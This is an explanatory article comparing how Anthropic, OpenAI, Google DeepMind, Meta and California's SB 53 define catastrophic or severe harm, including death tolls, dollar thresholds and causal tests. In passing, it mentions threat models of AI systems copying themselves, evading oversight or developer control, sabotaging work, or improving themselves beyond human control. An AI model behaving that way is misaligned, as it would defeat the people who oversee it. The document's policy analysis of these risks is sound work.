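# How frontier AI companies define catastrophic and severe harm

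## The first definitions put numbers on catastrophe, 2023

In a frontier safety policy, an AI company states which dangers from its most capable models it will guard against, and how. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first policy that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

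The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover only very large harms. Some other companies' policies also cover smaller ones. METR lists insecure code and illegal discrimination among the harms in the policy of Cohere, another AI developer. Anthropic addresses misinformation, bias, toxic output and customer privacy in other work, and OpenAI also treats its policy as one part of a wider approach to safety. A company that limits its policy in this way must separate the harms it covers from the rest, which it does by defining a word, usually "catastrophic" or "severe". The wording differs between companies and has changed since 2023.

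A catastrophic risk, in this setting, is the risk of a harm above the size that a particular policy or law sets, so the term's meaning depends on whose definition applies. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An attack that killed 5,000 people would have been a catastrophe under Anthropic's first definition without threatening humanity's survival.

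### From a definition to a safeguard

A harm definition sets the scope of a policy. Within that scope, the company chooses capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards.

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) describes three steps. Staff first draw up threat models that specify who might attempt what kind of attack, by what method, against which target, and with what likelihood and consequences. They then work out which model abilities would raise the risk of that attack well above its present level. Last, they look for measurable warning signs of those abilities and test new models for them.

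A deliberately released pathogen could kill thousands of people, so biological weapons fall within the scope. A model reaches AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could give an attacker substantially more help with such weapons than a search engine or a textbook would. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them. Before releasing the model, the company would have world-class experts try to extract significant help with catastrophic misuse, and would go ahead only if they failed. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

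Anthropic defines every level in terms of catastrophe. Models at the first level, such as a chess program, obviously pose no risk of one. Models at the second level, where Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, show early signs of the abilities that would create such a risk. A different definition of catastrophe would therefore change where the levels begin. If the threshold were fifty deaths, help with an ordinary bomb might count, and models would reach the third level sooner.

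One threshold is tied less closely to the definition because it doesn't involve a death toll. A model also reached ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided. One such task was writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. In *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's policy against British government guidance, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) found it difficult to translate this pass mark into a level of risk to society.

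### Anthropic's definition, September 2023

Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation" and gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of the scale. The devastation also had to be "directly caused by an AI model" and be something that "wouldn't have occurred without it".

Strictly, the definition covers large-scale devastation, and the numbers only illustrate it, since they are introduced with "for example". In a footnote, Anthropic came closer to treating them as a measure, writing that it had in mind events "of the magnitude" of those figures, but this still gives no exact cut-off. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took "thousands of deaths" to mean 1,000 or more, which is a sensible working figure, though the phrase could be read literally as at least 2,000.

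Either the death toll or the financial cost is enough by itself, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could still qualify. A blackout that killed 200 people and cost $20 billion would fall below both thresholds. The definition does not count injuries or political damage, such as the collapse of an elected government without bloodshed.

Harm "directly caused by an AI model" can include harm that a person causes with a model's help. Anthropic named deliberate misuse as one of two sources of catastrophic risk, the other being models that act autonomously against the intent of their designers or users. In its announcement of the policy, on the same day, the company gave bioweapons made by terrorists or states as an example of devastation that a model "directly causes". The phrase is still harder to apply than it looks, because a literal reading would exclude the case to which the policy gives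 most attention, a terrorist who builds a weapon with a model's help. In that case, the terrorist's own act comes between the model and the deaths.

Anthropic clarified in the footnote that the word excludes "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which it called important but outside the document's scope. It gave no examples, though unrest after mass unemployment might be one. It also gave no reason. Four months earlier, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had made a similar exclusion in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They left out what they called structural risks because these depend so heavily on forces outside the model that testing the model reveals little about them. The same reasoning fits Anthropic's policy, since its thresholds rest on tests.

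The last condition, that the devastation would not have happened without the model, is a counterfactual test. It keeps a company from having to answer for harm that people could do anyway with library books. But nobody can establish in advance that a particular attack would never have happened without the model, so Anthropic based its thresholds on risk instead of single events. For a model to count as ASL-3, access to it had to "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with a baseline of resources such as search engines and textbooks.

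The counterfactual condition also creates a loophole. If a rival's model would have given an attacker the same help, the disaster would have happened anyway, so each company could use the other's model as an excuse. Anthropic closed the loophole in a separate footnote by excluding other companies' language models from the baseline, reasoning that one dangerous model does not make another acceptable.

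The figures are a minimum, since Anthropic wrote that "the long tail of catastrophes could be significantly worse than even this". The definition does not mention extinction, but Anthropic clearly had much larger disasters in view. Its early sketch of a fourth safety level included systems that could cause "millions of deaths" if deployed without safeguards. It also committed to usage rules against generating content that could put the continued existence of humankind at severe risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer defines "catastrophic risk" with numbers and uses the term in what the company calls its plain meaning.

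### OpenAI's definition, December 2023

OpenAI used the word "catastrophic" before defining it. Its *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced a new team under Aleksander Madry, listed several areas of catastrophic risk: persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that replicate and adapt by themselves. It did not say how much harm would count as catastrophic. The company also ran a contest for ideas on preventing "catastrophic misuse". The winning entries described misuses ranging from setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country to interfering with a patient's dose of medicine, which suggests how broadly the undefined word can be read.

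OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on December 18, defines catastrophic risk in its first footnote as any risk that could bring about "the severe harm or death of many individuals" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI expressly counts existential risk as one kind of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's dollar threshold is of the same order as Anthropic's. Its wording on harm to people is broader, because it includes serious injury as well as death, but also vaguer, because it uses "many" instead of a number. A reader cannot tell whether a hundred victims would be enough, and can only guess from the dollar threshold that OpenAI had far more in mind. "Severe harm" here means harm to an individual. OpenAI later used the phrase for the whole class of harms, and specified thousands of victims, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*.

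Anthropic describes a harm, whereas OpenAI's footnote describes a risk that "could result" in one. Taken literally, that is a very low bar, since many technologies could conceivably cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The definition sets no minimum likelihood, so OpenAI has to rely on its thresholds to separate the risks that matter from those that don't.

OpenAI set these thresholds in four fields: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. It described them as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. Each field has four risk levels, from low to critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop one further only if it scored high or below. The company called its estimates of the levels speculative.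 The figure of hundreds of billions of dollars does not appear again in any of the levels. A death toll appears once, in the reasoning for the critical level of CBRN threats, where OpenAI wrote that a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known class could cause "millions of deaths". OpenAI did not explain how it derived the other levels from the scale of harm in the footnote.

OpenAI attached no causal condition to its definition, which makes a difference in the persuasion category. A model reached the high level there if its content was as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", because such a model "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". Anthropic's footnote would probably exclude an election swung by AI-written material as a societal process in which AI plays an indirect part, since the result depends on the choices of millions of voters. OpenAI's wording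 does not exclude it on those grounds, although a swung election does not obviously involve many deaths or a vast economic loss. OpenAI's document does use some counterfactual reasoning. For instance, a model scored low on chemical and biological threats if it was about as useful to an attacker as textbooks and search engines.

The thresholds also reflect the mention of existential risk. OpenAI's critical level of autonomy included models that can carry out AI research entirely by themselves. OpenAI said it was worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps improving itself faster than people can anticipate or react to.

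### Five questions for any definition

The two texts suggest questions to ask about any definition of catastrophic harm, including how many people the harm must affect, how much money it must cost, and what causal link it must have to the model.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI settled whether the harm must come from a single incident or may be the sum of many. If criminals used a model to commit a million frauds of $200,000 each, the total would be $200 billion, within both companies' range, though no single fraud would be a disaster. Anthropic's footnote refers to "events", which suggests single occurrences, but the company did not rule out adding them up. OpenAI's phrase about risks that could "result in" economic damage is compatible with a running total, and its reasoning about cybersecurity included concern about the quantity of attacks as well as their quality.

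The other question is whether the definition includes extinction. This affects what a company must prepare for, because safeguards that suffice against a disaster with thousands of victims may be useless against something much worse. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) said that AI with the potential to cause human extinction might require major advances in the basic science of AI safety, and that a policy might commit its company to pause indefinitely until those advances were made.

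| Question | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How many people? | Thousands of deaths, as an example | "Many individuals", dead or severely harmed; no number |
| How much money? | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| What causal link to the model? | Direct cause, and no such harm without the model; broad societal processes excluded | No condition |
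| One incident or a sum of many? | Unclear; the footnote refers to "events" | Unclear |
| Does it reach up to extinction? | By implication; far worse catastrophes are in view | Yes, expressly |

### Where the figures came from

Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. OpenAI acknowledged the organisations that had published responsible scaling policies, and it encouraged others to do the same.

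METR published its own account of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic released its policy. METR recommended that a policy cover limits on dangerous abilities, protections, testing, a response when a model passes the limits, and accountability. It used pandemics and self-copying AI systems as examples of the dangers, but did not specify how many deaths or how many dollars of damage would make a harm catastrophic.

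The closest earlier wording is in the May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which described extreme risks as those with damage on the scale of "tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic or environmental damage. The dollar figure matches both companies', but the number of lives is ten times Anthropic's. The paper also counted disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, as extreme, a criterion neither company adopted. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Christiano co-wrote it, so people close to both companies had published the dollar figure before either policy appeared. This is circumstantial evidence at best that the companies took the figure from the paper, since neither named it as a source. The paper gives its figures as an example and does not explain how they were derived.

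No known source explains why Anthropic chose thousands of deaths over hundreds, or why both companies settled on hundreds of billions of dollars. The closest to an explanation is an interview from the time in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that "there is always some level of arbitrariness in drawing boundaries", but McCandlish was talking about the safety levels rather than the thresholds for deaths or dollars.

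The number of deaths, at least, resembles one that safety regulators already used. Anderson-Samways and colleagues drew on a survey of how often countries and industries would tolerate an accident that kills 1,000 people or more. The most lenient limit was one such event in 10,000 years, which the British Health and Safety Executive set in 1991 and later made ten times stricter. The strictest, for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic, was one in ten billion years. Those regulators set a maximum frequency for accidents of a given size, whereas in 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI defined a size but used phrases such as "substantially increase" for the acceptable likelihood.

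## The term severe harm takes over, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind published its first frontier safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, on 17 May 2024, five months after OpenAI's. The framework covers "severe risks" and gives no figures for deaths or damage, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had used the word "catastrophic" and attached figures to it. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the framework's purpose was to identify future capabilities that "could cause severe harm" and put safeguards in place. OpenAI switched to "severe harm" in April 2025 and gave a figure for it, while Anthropic kept "catastrophic".

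Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, its staff trace the main paths by which a model could cause harm in a dangerous field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and then work out the minimum abilities a model would need. The size of the harm determines which paths they trace. In version 1.0, the company described the levels only as points at which models "may pose heightened risk", without saying what kind of risk. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it wrote "heightened risk of severe harm", and it has kept that wording since.

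### Four versions without a figure

None of the framework's four versions ties a threshold to a number of deaths or a sum of money, but each includes wording that suggests the scale of harm the company has in mind.

Version 1.0 mostly ranks harms without measuring them. One biological threshold covers a model that increases a non-expert's ability to cause "severe harm" by helping them develop known agents. Another covers a model that helps experts with new agents that could lead to "an incident of high severity". The most concrete wording is in cybersecurity, where Google DeepMind gives the disruption of critical national infrastructure as an example of a severe attack. The harm from such an attack could still vary widely, since a regional power cut may last an hour or a month.

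In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) came closer to specifying a death toll. A model reached the threshold for CBRN weapons if it substantially increased the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause a "mass casualty event". Emergency services use that term for any incident with more casualties than local ambulances and hospitals can handle, so it may mean a few dozen casualties and does not imply thousands of deaths. The numbers in version 2.0 measured what a model can do. One threshold was a tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact cyberattacks, and another gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example. The company cautioned that it was unclear how far its capability levels would translate into real-world harm.

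Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September 2025, no longer includes the numbers or the "mass casualty event". Its three misuse thresholds cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, harmful manipulation. The manipulation threshold concerns a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. All three thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

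Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, expected deaths rise by 100 a year. On one reading of the phrase, the company must judge whether those 100 deaths are "severe". On another, any real increase in the attack's likelihood counts because the attack itself would be severe. Google DeepMind did not say which it meant, and the two readings could lead to very different thresholds.

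"Additional" is clearer, because Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that it means additional to a baseline without generative AI. That baseline excludes rivals' models, but the company does consider them when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold. It reasons that if similar models with few safeguards are already public, the extra risk from its own is probably low. Anthropic had rejected that argument in 2023.

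### Significant but not severe

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has a second, lower set of two thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. These refer to harm that the company describes as "significant but not severe". A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that cause such harm. The other level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it runs in.

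This version also has a glossary, which defines terms such as "model", "alert threshold" and "safety case" but not severe harm or significant harm. The boundary between these two grades of harm still affects what Google DeepMind requires. The company requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. A safety case is an argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. For a model that has reached only a tracked level, the company requires an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

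The stealth threshold shows why a missing definition matters. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind made an almost identical description a critical level, which by definition indicates a heightened risk of severe harm, although it called the level illustrative and attached no formal criteria to it. In version 3.1 it is a tracked level. The company may have concluded that the ability is less dangerous than it had thought, or it may have narrowed what it counts as severe. Its list of changes gives no reason for the move, and it issued no press release, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). Outsiders could tell which explanation is right if the company stated how it measures severity.

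### A boundary left to society

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately left the exact threshold unspecified. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) The paper excludes harms that already happen regularly, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car, since human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. It counts an existential catastrophe as severe. For everything in between, it says the question "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and belongs to society, based on its collective tolerance for risk.

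This definition applies to the paper, and the company has not written it into the framework. It is still good evidence of the company's thinking, because Rohin Shah and several of his co-authors on the paper also developed the framework. They describe the framework in the paper as how Google DeepMind puts its strategy against misuse into practice.

Shah and colleagues also argued that a developer can handle most risks by releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it, but that severe harms call for precautions before anyone has seen them happen. This gives the term a rough meaning without a number, in which a harm is severe if it is too large to learn about by experience. That sensibly separates a car crash from a pandemic, but it helps less with an attack that kills 300 people, which is neither routine nor obviously a harm to humanity. Google DeepMind still has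 to judge such cases even if it leaves the answer to society, because it can't decide whether a model has reached a critical level without some idea of which harms are severe.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments had taken up part of this question a year earlier. On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind released its framework, 16 companies made voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates among them.

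The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to set thresholds at which "severe risks posed by a model or system" would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company also promised that, in the most extreme circumstances, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies were to publish their policies before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to take advice on the thresholds from their home governments and others where appropriate.

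This made "severe" a shared term, but each company could still define it as it chose. A severe risk is also not quite the same as a risk of severe harm. Risk combines size and likelihood, so a company could call the near-certainty of a moderate harm a severe risk. Statements accompanying the announcement suggest how differently the signatories understood their task. Yoshua Bengio, who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed a promise to halt models that present "extreme risks". Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, was encouraged that the industry was focusing on "the most pressing concerns", among which he named misinformation, data security and bias. Anthropic's 2023 policy had left misinformation and bias to other work.

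The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 nations agreed at the close of the summit to develop shared thresholds of their own. These would include when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards, for example by helping someone build biological or chemical weapons.

### OpenAI puts a number on severe harm

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm". It defined this as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version had the same economic figure but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands.

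In 2023, "severe harm" had meant an injury to one person. It now meant the whole class of disasters that the policy covers, and an injury to one person was called a "grave injury" instead.

OpenAI still counts the injured as well as the dead, which makes its threshold lower than Anthropic's 2023 figure of thousands of deaths. If a nerve agent killed 300 people and left 4,000 with permanent damage to their lungs or nerves, the attack would be a severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but the death toll would fall short of Anthropic's figure.

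The new text also defines a harm instead of a risk, so a remote possibility of enormous losses no longer meets the definition by itself. OpenAI addresses likelihood elsewhere. It sets its thresholds at abilities that bring a "meaningful" increase in the risk of severe harm and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk, without quantifying either term.

OpenAI's 2023 definition expressly included existential risk, which the 2025 definition does not mention. The 2025 definition still covers it, since human extinction would exceed any threshold of thousands of deaths. But readers now have to infer that OpenAI is preparing for something so large from its highest thresholds, which it calls Critical. One covers AI that improves itself so fast that people might lose control of it. If a model reached a Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified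 adequate safeguards.

OpenAI did not say why it changed the term. None of the twelve entries in its change log concerns the definition, and the phrase "catastrophic risk" still appears in an appendix about the staff group that reviews the evidence. The company said it set a high threshold because it wanted the most severe risks to "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude" and had other safety measures for smaller harms. These reasons do not explain its particular choice of threshold, since they would equally support one of hundreds or tens of thousands of victims.

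### Severity as one test among five

A capability that threatens severe harm receives OpenAI's closest attention only if the risk meets five criteria. It must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. It must be measurable, meaning that tests can track the potential for that harm. It must be severe under OpenAI's definition. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost or with the same kind of attacker, using the tools that existed without frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a baseline year. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

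The "net new" test is a version of Anthropic's 2023 counterfactual condition that adds a date to compare against. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists similar criteria in its survey of company policies, *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The Forum says such policies are most valuable where a model adds to existing dangers, the effects could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to extreme harm, and the impact could be immediate or irreversible.

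OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows that the severity of a potential harm is not enough for a capability to be tracked. Few harms could be greater, yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked group to a category for further research. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which is in effect a problem of measurement.

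OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead address it through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria but did not specify which one it failed. It was probably severity, because OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, and a manipulated election has no obvious death toll. Persuasion may also have failed the criterion on the speed of harm, since opinions tend to shift slowly and people can push back.

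Five months later, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its framework. It agreed that such harm unfolds more slowly and that society has defences against it, but treated these as reasons not to require costlier security. Its definition has no figures, so the company did not have to show that manipulation could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

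OpenAI acknowledged that its criteria drew in part on Meta's. Meta (2025) had published its policy in February 2025. That policy included four of the five criteria, all except measurability, and used "catastrophic" instead of "severe". Meta calls an outcome catastrophic if it would have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". The definition gives no number of deaths or dollars, and the word "potentially" means that the effects need not be permanent.

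The same sentence appears in version 2 of Meta's policy, which the company renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026 and announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta also lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, and some look much smaller than the harms in OpenAI's definition. The cybersecurity outcomes involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and one scenario includes the theft of a single company's critical intellectual property. Another outcome is large-scale fraud, through scams that automation makes cheaper to run against many victims at once. Meta therefore counts a harm made up of many small losses, a case that Anthropic and OpenAI left unsettled in 2023, but it does not say how large the total must be.

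## The law sets a lower threshold and companies keep two definitions, 2025 to 2026

California defined "catastrophic risk" in law in September 2025, when it enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's 2023 definition and OpenAI's 2025 definition both described much larger harms, with thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and both companies now use the legal definition in one document and their own in another.

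### What the statute counts

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute to" harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
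- acts with no meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This list restricts the definition as much as the figures do. A blackout that killed 200 people and cost $20 billion would have fallen below Anthropic's 2023 figures but far exceeds California's. It would meet the legal definition if a model attacked the power grid by itself, but probably not if a criminal directed the model step by step, because a person would be overseeing the model, and the model would neither have helped with a listed weapon nor escaped anyone's control.

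The statute's financial threshold covers fewer kinds of loss than the companies' thresholds do. It counts damage to property or loss of it, including intangible property, whereas OpenAI counts economic losses of any kind. Wages and output lost in a long blackout might not qualify under the statute.

The statute's causal test is looser than Anthropic's 2023 test, which required that a model "directly" cause the devastation. Under the statute, a model that helps a terrorist build a weapon contributes materially to the deaths even though the terrorist releases the weapon. The statute excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's model gives out the same information, an excuse Anthropic's first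 policy had already ruled out. The statute also excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so a lawful military operation falls outside the definition regardless of how many people it kills.

SB 53 does not specify how likely a harm must be before the risk is "material", and it lets each developer choose its own capability thresholds. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law does not itself forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Companies can more easily accept a low threshold that leads to assessment and disclosure than one that could halt development, as OpenAI's highest thresholds can.

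Some of the law's reporting duties apply to incidents with far fewer than 50 victims. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if it loses control of a frontier model and even one person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.

### From 100 people to 50

The number of people was higher in an earlier version of the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, gives it as more than 100. By the time the committee considered the bill again in September, the number was more than 50, and several other parts of the definition had changed.

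| Part of the definition | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts the attack or assists in it | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
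| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |

The committee's September analysis lists how legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. The list does not include the lower threshold for the number of people harmed, which broadens the definition. Most of the other changes in the table narrow it. Under the July version, an attack in which a gang used a model to help shut down hospitals could have met the definition if enough patients died. The enacted text covers that attack only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

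The change from a "scheme, or course of conduct" to a single incident affects whether many small harms count together, which Anthropic and OpenAI left unsettled in 2023. A million frauds of $200,000 each, run by one criminal group, could have counted as a single scheme under the July text. Under the final text, each fraud would probably be a separate incident, far below $1 billion. According to the same analysis, a fall in share prices does not count as property damage, which removes the easiest way for an incident to reach $1 billion.

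The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. That review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which covers significant effects on the European market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no figures for casualties or damage.

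### Anthropic's policy without a definition

Anthropic supported SB 53, but its policy no longer defined catastrophic risk when the law passed. The company had dropped its 2023 definition when it rewrote the policy as version 2.0 in October 2024. The new version has a glossary for terms such as "capability report" and "effective compute", but neither the glossary nor the main text specifies how much harm is catastrophic. Anthropic did not include the omission in its list of notable changes.

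Anthropic's policy lacked a definition until February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from May of that year, does not include one, and Anthropic describes the preceding version, 2.1, as minor updates to the capability thresholds. For 16 months, therefore, the company promised not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but did not specify how large that harm had to be.

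Anthropic's capability thresholds did not set a minimum scale of harm either. A model reached the main weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. That wording would cover a crude device that kills five people as well as an engineered virus. Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of the particular weapons capabilities that concerned it, but treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

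Anthropic could apply this threshold without a general definition because staff could test a model against the list. The lack of a definition mattered more for dangers that had no threshold yet. Anthropic put sophisticated cyberattacks in a separate category for investigation because it did not yet know what threshold or safeguards they needed. Outsiders had no stated scale of harm to help them judge whether that decision was right.

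### A term used in its plain meaning

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reintroduced a loose definition of "catastrophic risk". It took effect on 24 February, less than two months after SB 53. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that the term broadly covers the risk of the gravest harms that advanced AI could do. It gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The company uses the term "in its plain meaning" and does not adopt any statutory definition. It addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The footnote is unchanged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

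The plain meaning and the examples in this explanation imply different thresholds. In ordinary speech, a dam failure that kills 300 people is a catastrophe, but it is far from an existential threat. Anthropic has raised its threshold far above the thousands of deaths it gave in 2023 if the examples set the scale, but it may have lowered the threshold if the plain meaning does.

The rest of the policy suggests that the term still covers harms smaller than the examples. The first capability threshold in version 3.4 concerns models that could significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree make and use known chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A chemical attack by a small group could kill thousands of people but would be unlikely to destabilise global systems. Anthropic presumably means the term to cover such an attack,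 since otherwise it would have little reason to mention chemical weapons in that threshold.

The examples do broaden the term in another way. Anthropic excluded broad societal processes in 2023, but "destabilization of global systems" could describe a political or economic breakdown with no clear death toll. One threshold in version 3.4 similarly covers AI that automates research so fast that it could threaten international security or disrupt the global balance of power. Another covers sabotage by an AI system that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The harm may then come long after the model's actions, a much looser link than the direct causation Anthropic once required.

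### COVID-19 as a yardstick

Anthropic gives one measure of scale, for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 set the threshold at models that could significantly help a group such as a moderately funded team of experts produce weapons whose damage might go "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In version 3.4, the weapons need only have the potential for consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. According to Anthropic's list of changes, version 3.3, from May 2026, revised this threshold to "better track the threat model of concern".

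Governments have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19 to the World Health Organization. Even the lower of the two yardsticks is therefore thousands of times the smallest death toll that Anthropic had in mind in 2023, and more than 100,000 times California's figure. That yardstick applies to only one threshold and does not define catastrophe in general. Anthropic also does not specify whether "consequences" means deaths, economic losses or both.

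Anthropic's revision lowered the amount of harm required to meet the threshold but arguably raised the required ability. Previously, a model had to be able to "significantly help". It must now be able to replace the rare experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing such weapons, so that a well-funded team could manage the whole project without recruiting one.

### Anthropic's two documents

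Anthropic uses the legal definition in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the framework to 19 December 2025 and reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

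It makes sense for the definitions to differ, because a legislature needs a threshold that a court can apply, and a company may want its voluntary policy to concentrate on the very largest dangers. But "catastrophic risk" now has different meanings in two documents from the same company, which could have legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A statement that a model poses almost no catastrophic risk could be true if the term means a threat to global systems and false if it means 51 serious injuries.

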